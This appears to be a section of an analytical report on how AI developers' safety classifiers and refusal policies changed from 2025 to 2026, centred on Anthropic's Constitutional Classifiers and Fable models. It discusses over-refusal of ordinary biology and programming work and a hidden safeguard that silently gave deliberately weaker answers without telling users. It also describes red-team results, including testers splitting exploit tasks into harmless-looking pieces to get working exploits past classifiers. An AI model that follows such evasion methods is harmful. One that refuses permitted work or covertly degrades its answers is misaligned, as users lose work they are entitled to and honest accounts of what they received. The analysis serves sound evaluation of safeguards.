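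The last row describes the January 2026 system. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took its finder 30 hours. No technique worked on all eight questions.

One vulnerability is too few for a precise comparison. If the new system were as vulnerable as the one in the first row, it would still do at least this well about 15% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the benefit of reading both sides of the conversation, which all three later systems do. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, and chance would produce a gap that large from the first system only about 4% of the time. Both calculations assume that attempts are independent, but they are not, because one tester may send thousands of similar prompts.

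The testing conditions also changed, mostly in ways that made the later systems easier to attack. Testers of the last two systems saw practice questions with the grading criteria and could earn more. Cunningham and colleagues also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have shifted the results in either direction.

A bounty programme only shows what its participants could do in the time they had. The public demonstration in 2025 took about 3,700 hours, roughly twice as long as the bounty programme, and participants found its universal jailbreak near the end. Experts outside the programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, with substantial effort and automated tools.

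Many successful attacks leave the attacker with a less capable model. Cunningham and colleagues measured two that cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74% to 49% and 32%. But defenders can't rely on this loss. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that a well-resourced attacker could evade Anthropic's deployed biology classifier on at least 92% of test prompts while losing less than 5% of the model's capability.

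### Where the gain went

From the first system in the table to the last, compute use fell by 96.5%, high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt by 73%, and refusals by 32%. A 96.5% reduction in the 2025 overhead of 23.7% would leave 0.8%, which is consistent with the roughly 1% given in Anthropic's summary of the research, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

The final step looks different from the overall trend. The January 2026 design used one eighth as much compute as the third system, but refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% of requests. Some of that rise may come from changes in what people asked. If not, Anthropic accepted slightly more refusals in exchange for a system that used much less compute and was at least as hard to attack, so pleasing users was not its only aim.

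Lower cost helps safety indirectly. A company has an ongoing reason to weaken or drop a safeguard that adds nearly a quarter to the cost of every answer, and that reason mostly disappears when the safeguard adds only 1%.

### Did refusals really fall by 87%?

Anthropic claims an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests since the original system. That comes from dividing 0.05 by 0.38. If the two figures were comparable, refusals would have fallen from about 3,800 to 500 per million, but they differ in several ways:

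- The 0.38 is an increase over what Claude already refused, while the 0.05 is the share of requests that the classifiers blocked. This matters less than it seems to, because an increase leaves out requests that the classifier and Claude would both have refused. The old classifiers' own blocking rate was therefore at least 0.38%.
- The old figure counts conversations and the new one counts queries. If a conversation contained five queries on average, 0.05% of queries could affect up to 0.25% of conversations, and the drop would be only about a third.
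- The old classifier covered chemical weapons alone. Another early version covering all four kinds of weapon refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic, and measured from there the drop would be 97%.
- The old sample came from Claude.ai's Free and Pro users, and the new one from traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the newer traffic includes more programming work, fewer requests would touch on chemistry or biology in the first place.

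These differences bias the estimate in different directions, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 87%. The refusal rates in the table are more comparable, because Cunningham and colleagues measured all four in production on systems covering the same kinds of weapon. They show a drop of about a third, from 730 to 500 per million.

Most of the improvement also seems to have come before the new design. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said it had already cut false positives tenfold since first describing the classifiers, and by half since May. A tenfold cut is 90%, slightly more than the 87% cut it announced four months later. Both September figures fit the table well, since a tenth of 0.38% is 0.038% and half of 0.073% is about 0.037%.

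By then a false positive also disrupted users less, because Anthropic let them continue an interrupted conversation with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that it considered less dangerous in this area. This was an early form of the fallback it later used for Fable 5.

### What the paper leaves out about misses

Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused, including any it was right to refuse. False positives are therefore at most 500 per million queries. The paper doesn't report how many of those 500 refusals were correct, so readers can't calculate the classifier's precision.

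The miss rate, or the share of prohibited requests that get through, is also not reported, and it can't be worked out from the refusal rate. Suppose 100 of a million requests are prohibited. A system that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 405 others has a refusal rate of 0.05%. A system that catches 50 and wrongly blocks 450 has the same refusal rate but misses ten times as many prohibited requests.

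The results from the paid testers don't fill this gap. They include only techniques that worked on at least six of eight questions, so they leave out any that worked on five, even though five detailed answers about a weapon could be a serious failure. The paper also reports how often stored attacks succeed against several classifiers, but the thresholds were set on WildChat conversations, and the attacks came from people trying to break earlier systems, not from ordinary traffic.

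Misses can also happen when a classifier flags an answer but the system stops it too late. During the prototype test, a software fault let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. In a separate check, the classifiers stopped the answer only after some harmful detail had reached the user in about 1.2% of attempts.

Anthropic could use information it already collects to estimate how many jailbreaks its live system misses. Its safeguards plan includes more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks after the conversation, when speed matters less. The number of exchanges that those classifiers flag but the live system let through would be a minimum count of misses, and publishing it would not reveal how the attacks worked. Anthropic also said in 2025 that it could retrain its classifiers quickly on newly discovered jailbreaks, so the time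 between discovery and repair would be useful to know.

### Same rules, more capable models

There is little sign that refusals fell because Anthropic had quietly widened what it permitted. Anthropic describes the protections it activated with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as narrowly focused on certain tasks in developing the four kinds of weapon. Its help page for the later model, *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, describes the same scope. All four systems in the table also cover these weapons. Anthropic changed the scope of its biology safeguards only later, with Claude Fable 5.

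A change in the details of the constitution is harder to rule out. Cunningham and colleagues don't print theirs, and small edits to the list of permitted content can lower refusals noticeably. Sharma and colleagues expanded their list substantially after their prototype refused so many requests. Without both constitutions, a reader can't tell whether similar edits allowed anything new. Anthropic's plan also lets some users reach models without these filters, but nothing suggests that it exempted more users because the classifiers improved.

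Anthropic did use the classifiers to take on a different kind of risk, that of releasing more capable models. In February 2025 it wrote that it was developing better defences against jailbreaks so that it could "safely deploy increasingly capable models". Its policy allowed it to release a model with dangerous weapons-related abilities only if safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with these classifiers in place, as a precaution in case the model had such abilities. By Anthropic's own account, this is offsetting, though it involved a more capable model rather than a looser refusal policy.

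Whether the trade raised or lowered total harm depends on how much more dangerous the new model was. In Anthropic's automated tests, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, a factor of about 20. If real attacks had resembled the test prompts, each success would have had to become about 20 times as harmful to cancel the gain. Real attackers adapt, as participants in the public demonstration did, so a smaller increase could have been enough.

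## Biology and cybersecurity safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with classifiers that covered a narrow set of weapons-related tasks. When it released the far more capable Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to nearly all of biology and much of cybersecurity. Over the next five months, it again allowed many of the requests that this extension had blocked. Anthropic presents this mostly as a fall in false positives. That is plausible for biology, but its announcements don't say how many harmful requests get through. There is better evidence on this for cybersecurity. Part of the improvement in cybersecurity comes from a new rule that lets users search for software vulnerabilities.

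### A launch with most biology blocked

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers with fewer safeguards to a small group of vetted organisations. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, Fable 5's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice to the user.

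Anthropic gives two reasons for no longer relying on the earlier, narrower biology classifiers. Well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos-class models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. They beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapists need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

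Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It later estimated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The broad filter therefore made an earlier release acceptable, but much of the burden fell on people with harmless biology questions.

According to the launch announcement, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including the many who use Claude only for programming or office work. If 3% of sessions touched on biology and the classifier fired in all of them, a biologist would run into the filter in every session about their work, but biology would add only 3 percentage points to the average.

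Complaints began within hours. IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5* reports that the immunologist Derya Unutmaz triggered the safeguards with standard cancer terminology. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* mentions sessions that stopped mid-task and quotes a joke that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". Joseph Perla, founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said the interventions were one reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

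Users were angrier about a safeguard they couldn't see. When someone asked for help developing advanced AI systems, Fable 5 gave a deliberately weaker answer without notifying them. Anthropic apologised within days and made these interventions visible. In its statement, reproduced in Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. This may also help explain why the biology filter was so broad, since every visible fallback shows an attacker which wording failed.

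### The safety margin and the August update

On August 7, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier, a change it illustrates with a diagram that ranks requests from clearly benign to clearly harmful. "Blocked" in this table means that a weaker model answers instead.

| Kind of biology request | Example | At launch | After August 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly benign | Understanding a lab result | Mostly blocked | Mostly allowed |
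| Very likely benign but close to dual-use (the safety margin) | Anthropic gives none | Blocked | Partly blocked |
| Dual-use | Virology, toxicology, molecular design | Blocked | Blocked |
| Clearly harmful | Developing a biological weapon | Blocked | Blocked |

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the constitution, with comments from experts inside and outside the company, and then retrained the classifier on new data. The boundary between allowed and blocked requests moved towards the dual-use area, and the safety margin narrowed.

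A safety margin protects against disguised requests as well as ordinary mistakes. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 4, but a disguise lowers its score to 2. A classifier with a threshold of 1 blocks it, but one with a threshold of 3 doesn't. A narrower margin could therefore make a classifier easier to evade, even if it still catches every undisguised request in a test.

Anthropic made a related point about cybersecurity when it restored access to Fable 5 after a suspension. Someone had reported a way past the safeguards, but Anthropic found that it allowed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. This margin of caution blocked low-risk work, as critics complained, but it also meant that this bypass did little damage.

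According to Anthropic, the new biology classifier distinguishes benign from dual-use requests better than the old one. If so, Anthropic could allow more benign requests without increasing the number of dangerous ones that get through.

The bell-curve model from the first section shows how much this matters. Suppose ordinary biology questions score N(0,1), restricted ones score N(3,1), and the launch classifier blocks 80% of the ordinary ones. Its threshold is then −0.84, and it misses about 6 restricted requests in 100,000. Cutting wrongful blocks by 85%, from 80% to 12%, means raising the threshold to about 1.17. If the classifier hasn't improved, it then misses about 3,400 restricted requests in 100,000. Retraining could give users the same 85% cut while keeping misses at 6, but it would have to raise the mean score of restricted requests from 3 to about 5.

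Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. "Generally" could mean 90% of the time or 99.99%, and the August announcement gives no miss rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has sections on how much harmful cybersecurity content the classifiers catch and how well they resist attack, but no equivalent sections for biology.

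The system card does give both kinds of error for the model's own behaviour, without the classifiers. Anthropic tested single requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages:

| Setting | Model | Helped with harmful requests | Refused benign requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai | Fable 5 | 0.46% | 0.59% |
| Claude.ai | Fable 5.1 | 0.47% | 0.34% |
| Developer interface, no added instructions | Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.01% |
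| Developer interface, no added instructions | Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0% |

Over-refusal fell on Claude.ai with no measurable rise in harmful answers. On the developer interface, harmful answers rose by about three quarters, mostly on illegal drugs, and over-refusal was already too low to fall much. Anthropic grades these answers strictly and counts as harmful some that discourage drug use but include procedural detail.

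The new model also did worse than Mythos 5 in longer conversations about biological weapons when tested without the instructions that Anthropic adds on Claude.ai. The classifier may therefore have to block slightly more than before. A table like this one for the June and August biology classifiers would show whether misses rose as false positives fell.

### What fell by 85%?

In August, Anthropic reported that the update had reduced "biology-related fallbacks" by about 85% across its products. That figure covers all fallbacks, whether or not the request was benign. In its September announcement of Fable 5.1, Anthropic made the narrower claim that the safeguards fire 85% less often on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine.

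The two statements aren't equivalent. Let b be the share of the original fallbacks that came from benign elementary and medical questions. If the classifier now fires 85% less often on those and just as often on everything else, total fallbacks fall by

0.85 × b

With b at 95%, the total falls by 81%, close enough to "about 85%". With b at 80%, it falls by only 68%. Both of Anthropic's statements can be roughly true if nearly all the original fallbacks came from elementary questions. This is realistic, since many more people ask about symptoms than about protein design. If elementary questions made up a smaller share, the August figure would mean that the classifier also fires less often on other biology requests, perhaps including some of the dual-use research that Anthropic still intends to block.

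Who can expect an improvement also depends on which questions the percentage covers. Axios reported that there would be 85% fewer interventions on "medical or biology questions", which could lead a drug researcher to think Fable 5.1 had become usable for her work. But Anthropic still sends life-sciences research to its Opus models, so she might notice no change, even though a nurse asking about a blood test would notice a large one.

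Neither figure includes the starting rate. If the launch classifier blocked 80% of elementary questions, an 85% reduction would leave 12% blocked, which would still annoy people. If it blocked 20%, the same reduction would leave 3%.

### The 60% fall in cybersecurity interventions

Fable 5.1 brought a similar improvement in cybersecurity, but Anthropic also changed a rule at the same time to let users ask the model to find vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which Anthropic considers more useful to attackers because attackers often lack the source code. They also still redirect requests for penetration testing (simulated attacks on a system) and for writing exploits (programs that take advantage of a vulnerability).

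The September announcement describes the resulting improvement as 60% fewer false positives. It also says that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can expect around 60% fewer interventions per session than with the previous safeguards on Fable 5. Interventions include correct blocks, so the two figures match only if nearly all interventions were false positives or if correct blocks fell by a similar proportion. If half of all interventions had been correct and the number of correct ones had stayed the same, a 60% fall in false positives would reduce interventions by only 30%.

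Blocking a search for vulnerabilities in source code was correct under the old rule and would be a false positive under the new one. Suppose Fable 5's classifiers intervened 100 times in some number of sessions, and Fable 5.1's intervene 40 times. The part of the fall that comes from greater accuracy depends on how many of the original 100 involved work that Anthropic has since permitted:

| Interventions on newly permitted work | Other interventions, before | Other interventions, after | Fall not explained by the permission |
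|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Anthropic says the permission explains the fall "in part", which rules out the first row, but it gives no figure to help choose among the others.

The two causes also affect each other. The system card credits the revised policy with reducing false positives on defensive tasks that Anthropic already allowed, such as secure coding and responding to an attack. This makes sense because many of those tasks resemble a search for vulnerabilities. When that search is prohibited, a classifier has to make the difficult distinction between finding a flaw and fixing one. When Anthropic permits both, the boundary of what is prohibited is further from ordinary defensive work, so a classifier of the same quality makes fewer mistakes on that work.

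As with OpenAI's Model Spec scores, counting only requests that the old and new policies treat the same way would mostly separate the effect of better classifiers from that of looser rules. One test in the system card comes close to this. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and found that Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though still more than Opus 5. So users gained more than permission to look for vulnerabilities, although the clearer boundary may account for some of the improvement.

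### What attackers got through

Anthropic published much more about what its classifiers missed in cybersecurity than in biology. Fable 5.1's classifiers got a perfect score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples. This is reassuring, but a perfect score doesn't show how much room for error remains. The examples also follow the current policy, so they don't measure the risk from requests that Anthropic newly allows.

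In a harder test, an automated attacker could send Fable 5.1 up to 400 messages, and could back up and try another approach whenever the classifier blocked it. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5. Gray Swan, a security company, also used an automated attacker and obtained useful information for none of 100 harmful queries and 2 of 100 dual-use ones. A result of 0 in 100 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3% on harmful queries.

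Trajectory Labs ran the most informative test. Its staff spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities. They reported 11 possible breaks, one of which Anthropic classified as permitted patching. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into pieces that looked defensive or educational, without revealing the overall aim to Fable 5.1. Four of those ten sessions produced a working exploit, with a weaker model supplying the critical steps.

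Under Anthropic's policy, the permitted pieces do not necessarily count as misses, even where the testers used them to build an exploit. The miss rate can therefore be low even when the model gives an attacker real help, and every new permission gives attackers more pieces to work with. Anthropic replies that these attacks took a lot of manual work and expects that the weaker models alone could have produced comparable results. If that is right, Fable 5.1 added little to what the testers could already do.

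### Looser rules for vetted users

Anthropic offers professionals trusted access as a way around the remaining restrictions. Trusted access began in cybersecurity with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic ran with the US government to give selected defenders early access to Mythos models. In June 2026 Anthropic expanded the project from about 50 organisations to roughly 200, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026).

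By September, two programmes were open to applicants or soon would be. The Cyber Verification Program offered weaker safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models for defensive work, with Mythos to follow. The Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants for Mythos 5.1, which was initially available only to US organisations.

Anthropic's plan for biologists became more cautious. In June it planned to give a small number of researchers Fable 5 with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed. By September it described safeguards designed for professional research, with all other safeguards still in place.

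Trusted access helps by reducing the share of users who intend harm. Suppose one in 10,000 people who want help with professional virology intends harm, and vetting rejects 99% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. Of a million applicants, about 900,000 honest ones and one malicious one get in. The malicious share falls about ninetyfold, though blocking everyone would also have kept out the one remaining malicious applicant.

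These numbers are invented, and the real catch rate is hard to know. Anthropic names state weapons programmes as a threat, and a state might be able to apply through a genuine laboratory. A malicious applicant who gets access may also be more dangerous than the average malicious user, since he probably has the training and equipment to act on the answers.

Anthropic also limits what users receive. Its Claude Security product scans code and suggests patches, and runs on Mythos 5.1 even for business customers who haven't joined a verification programme. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that the risk is much lower when users can get only a patch or an alert, because they can't steer the model towards an attack. It credits work on classifiers and other safeguards with letting the company "expand access to Mythos-class models". Here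 Anthropic does link better safeguards to wider access, so by its own account it is offsetting one with the other, though total risk didn't necessarily rise.

Trusted access can also distort the statistics for Fable. If biologists and security engineers move to Mythos, Fable's classifiers will intervene less often per session even if nobody has changed them.

### Was the original margin too wide?

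Anthropic's reason for narrowing the biology filter in August was that it had deliberately made the filter far broader at the June launch than it wanted, as it said at the time. The update mainly released questions that a medical student might ask, and still blocked dual-use research. The Next Web calls this a loosening, which it is compared with June, but Fable 5 still blocked much more biology after the update than Anthropic's earlier models did.

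The obvious objection is that the models were becoming more capable while the filters became narrower. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, this was true of some skills and not others. Anthropic tested the unrestricted Mythos versions:

| Test | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on virology questions with images | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Found a flaw in open-source software | 79.4% | 80.0% | 78.7% |
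| Wrote a complete exploit for the Firefox browser's code engine | 52.4% | 88.4% | 98.0% |

Biology red-teamers who had tried both Mythos models rated the newer one as equally or slightly less helpful for weapons work. Anthropic describes the newer model's overall gains in biology as modest, so the objection is fairly weak for that release. But all three models scored far above the human experts' average of 0.22 on the virology test, so Mythos 5 was already capable enough to be a concern.

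In cybersecurity, the table supports Anthropic's rule. Fable 5.1 is no better than Opus 5 at finding vulnerabilities in source code, which both models are allowed to do, but it is far better at writing exploits, which it is not allowed to do. Because Fable 5.1 is more capable, Anthropic also gave it a wider cybersecurity margin, so its classifiers fire more often than those on Opus 5. However, attackers can read open-source code as easily as defenders can, so allowing a vulnerability search that "skews toward defenders" still helps some attackers.

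In June, flagged biology requests fell back to Opus 4.8, but since August they have gone to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology, but it scores almost the same as Mythos 5.1 on the virology test and beat Mythos 5 on an older version of that test. If the gap is equally small for other dangerous tasks, switching models removes little of the risk, and most of the protection has to come from Opus 5's own safeguards. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic finds that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on those tasks.

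### Fable 5.2

The most recent change by December 2026 appears to be Fable 5.2, released on November 9. In early testing, it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocked in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

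If these figures could be combined with the earlier ones, Fable 5.2 would make 16% as many cybersecurity interventions as Fable 5 did at launch (0.4 × 0.4) and 9% as many in biology (0.15 × 0.6). The biology estimate is especially rough because the 85% reduction was for benign elementary questions, while the 40% reduction is for all biology blocks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also mentions the company had recently expanded both verification programmes, so some of the users who had triggered the classifiers may have moved to Mythos.

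Fable 5.2 kept the main restrictions, which block penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the same fallback models as before, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology, although the stronger Opus 5.5 was available by then.

However, the case for permitting vulnerability searches is weaker for this version. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of a set of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 78.3% for Mythos 5.1 and 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, reported that the new model roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding flaws. If Fable 5.2 keeps the permission introduced in September, as seems likely, an attacker who uses it to search open-source code will find more vulnerabilities than with Fable 5.1.

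## Looser rules without better safeguards, and stricter rules despite them

Between June and November 2026, Anthropic improved Fable's classifiers and let its users do more. It's hard to know without a comparison group whether the better safeguards led to the looser rules. If developers also loosen rules without better safeguards, and tighten them despite better ones, other causes must be at work. Meta, Google and xAI all made models more permissive without citing a better safeguard. Anthropic and OpenAI added stronger cybersecurity safeguards to two new models in 2026 and used them to block more.

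### Llama 4 and political questions

Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone can download, in April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that the models refuse less than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3.

Meta gives bias as its reason for having Llama answer more political questions. It argues that leading models have leaned left on these topics because of their training data, and it wants Llama to explain both sides of a dispute. In the same announcement, Meta describes several safeguards, including Llama Guard, a classifier for requests and answers, but doesn't present them as a reason for the change. It could hardly rely on Llama Guard to justify it, because outside developers choose whether to run the classifier.

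Meta also reports that Llama 4 is more balanced in which prompts it refuses, with "unequal" refusals below 1%. Some of this improvement may come from refusing fewer prompts. Suppose Meta tests mirrored pairs of prompts, one from each side of a dispute, and counts a pair as unequal if the model refuses only one of them. The share of unequal pairs can be at most twice the share of prompts refused. If refusals fall from 7% to 2% of prompts, that maximum falls from 14% to 4%, even if the model still refuses the same side every time.

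Most of the newly answered questions had probably been refused unnecessarily, so I doubt this change did much harm. It may also have helped open debate less than one might expect from the numbers, because a model can answer a question and still be evasive. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested models from Meta and four other developers. Its paper, *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), found them significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

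### Gemini 2.5 Flash and Google's own tests

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025) shows the model getting worse on safety. It compares two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.0 Flash. The changes below are in percentage points, and in the first three rows a positive number means more violations of Google's safety policies.

| Automated test | April 2025 preview | General release |
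|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Image prompts | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Prompts in several languages | −0.49 | +1.55 |
| Following instructions while remaining safe | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google says it had focused on making the model follow instructions, and that new models are more willing to answer prompts that older ones "may have incorrectly refused". Its staff reviewed the flagged answers by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or "not egregious". They found that the "not egregious" cases mostly involved requests for sexually suggestive or hateful content in creative work such as historical fiction.

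A false positive here is an answer that the automated grader wrongly marked as a violation. Google doesn't say how many of the flagged answers were false positives and how many were real but mild violations. If nearly all were false positives, the model barely changed, but if most were real violations, it did produce more hateful or sexual text. Google also doesn't give the starting rate.

Some evidence supports Google's position. A separate team tested the model with prompts withheld from its developers and found it about as safe as Gemini 2.0 Flash.

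Google doesn't attribute the change to a better safeguard, and it still lists hate speech and sexually explicit content among the things it tries to prevent. So the model seems to have become more permissive without a looser written rule. Better instruction-following could explain this by itself, since a model that follows instructions more readily may also follow more of the bad ones.

The trade-off can be avoided, though. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports text violations 3.9 points lower than Gemini 3 Flash's, with unjustified refusals still low.

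### Grok's "Spicy Mode"

xAI's assistant, Grok, runs inside the social network X, and xAI allowed it to make far more sexual content than its competitors did. Kapoor (2026), in *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, describes a "Spicy Mode" that produced explicit images from prompts as simple as "remove her clothes". People used it on photographs of real women and children. The nonprofit AI Forensics analysed more than 20,000 of Grok's images and found that over half showed people in "minimal attire". About 2% of those people appeared to be minors, which would mean roughly 200 images in that sample alone.

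Nolan (2026) reports in *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok's AI image generation* that researchers had found Grok producing thousands of non-consensual sexualised images an hour. xAI doesn't appear to have cited better safeguards as its reason for permitting sexual images.

In its first official response, quoted in *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced*, X threatened users who made illegal content with suspension and legal action. By January 9, 2026, xAI had limited image generation to paying subscribers to stop anonymous abuse, a step critics called "insulting". The limit is a little like trusted access, except that xAI can't tell from a subscription what someone intends to do.

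On January 14, X announced a filter meant to stop everyone, including subscribers, from using the Grok account to edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain and California had opened investigations. The Washington Times (2026) noted reports that such edits still worked, and Gizmodo described the measures as limited restrictions that differed between parts of X.

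X also blocked the generation of images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. The accuracy of xAI's filters can't explain why the rule differs between places, since the company presumably has the same technology everywhere.

### Opus 4.7 and stricter cybersecurity filtering

In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with new safeguards that detect and block high-risk cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides these requests into work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, and dual-use work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building tools for simulated attacks. Security professionals can apply to have the dual-use blocks lifted, but nobody can apply to have the others lifted.

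The filter also blocked people who weren't doing security work. SC Media, summarising a report in The Register, describes complaints about blocks on ordinary programming, structural biology and prompts in Russian. Claude Code users filed more than 30 such reports in April. These show that the problem was real but not how common it was, because most people who are wrongly blocked never report it.

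Anthropic added this filter mainly because of the rising capability of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it had announced a week earlier and kept to a limited release. Opus 4.7 was weaker at hacking than Mythos Preview, and Anthropic had experimented with reducing its hacking skills during training. Anthropic wanted to test the new safeguards on a less dangerous model before releasing Mythos-class models widely. The filter made the rules stricter in the short term, but it was meant to let Anthropic take on more risk later.

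Anthropic also found Opus 4.7 "modestly weaker" than its predecessor at avoiding overly detailed harm-reduction advice about controlled drugs. One release can therefore be stricter about hacking and laxer about drugs, which an overall rating of the model would not show.

### GPT-6 Astra and exploits

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. While OpenAI was testing it on 20 recent vulnerabilities in a browser engine, Astra found and exploited two previously unknown ones.

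OpenAI's *Safety overview* cites this capability as the reason for significantly stronger protections. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version reviews and patches code but refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits, which show that a flaw can be used in an attack.

Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The failure rate therefore fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%, but a similar rise in the harm from each successful jailbreak would cancel that gain.

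These percentages measure how well the models follow a rule, so they don't show that the rule itself became stricter. The clearest evidence of a stricter rule is that Astra refuses a broader range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend" at launch. Anthropic had taken a similar approach with Fable 5, which one of its managers called "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic relaxed Fable's filters within months, and OpenAI may do the same with Astra. Whether a case counts as stricter or looser can therefore depend on when it is assessed.

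Greater capability led OpenAI to tighten its rules for the public, but the company was loosening them for vetted professionals. In August 2026, three days after saying it was slowing Astra's release, it introduced GPT-5.6-Cyber, trained partly "to reduce refusals" on some higher-risk dual-use tasks. It later gave selected security teams GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised vulnerability research. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that GPT-6 Cyber comes with checks on whether the model's behaviour matches the user's authorisation.

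### All the cases in one table

The table sorts the cases by what happened to ordinary users and leaves out trusted access. A case counts as more permissive if the model answers more, or if the developer said it would, whether or not the developer rewrote a policy.

| | More permissive | Unchanged or stricter |
|---|---|---|
| **Better safeguard** | GPT-5 on crime; ChatGPT's mental-health limits (as announced); Fable 5 on biology, August 2026; Fable 5.1 on vulnerability searches | Constitutional Classifiers to January 2026; ChatGPT's shelved adult mode; ChatGPT for Teens; Grok's image-editing filter; Opus 4.7 on hacking; GPT-6 Astra on hacking |
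| **No better safeguard cited** | OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec; Llama 4; Gemini 2.5 Flash; Grok's Spicy Mode | Grok's limit to paying subscribers; Fable 5 on biology at launch |

The lower left cell shows that developers can loosen rules without citing a better safeguard. Some may have had one and not mentioned it, but the reasons they gave, such as bias and instruction-following, have little to do with catching misuse.

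The upper right cell is weaker evidence against offsetting than it looks. For Opus 4.7 and Grok's image filter, the developers built the new safeguards to enforce stricter rules, so there was no extra safety gain that could justify permitting more. The Constitutional Classifiers are a better test because they became more accurate over about a year while the rules apparently stayed the same. Even then, Anthropic used them to justify releasing more capable models.

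### Competition, complaints, politics and capability

Competition fits the case of Llama 4 well. Meta compared the model's political answers with Grok's, and *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (Axios, 2025) describes both as positioned to answer what other models refuse. But competition is always present, so it doesn't easily explain why a developer loosens one rule and tightens another in the same month. Anthropic and OpenAI also blocked work that paying security customers wanted done, despite competition, although both then competed for those customers by offering trusted access.

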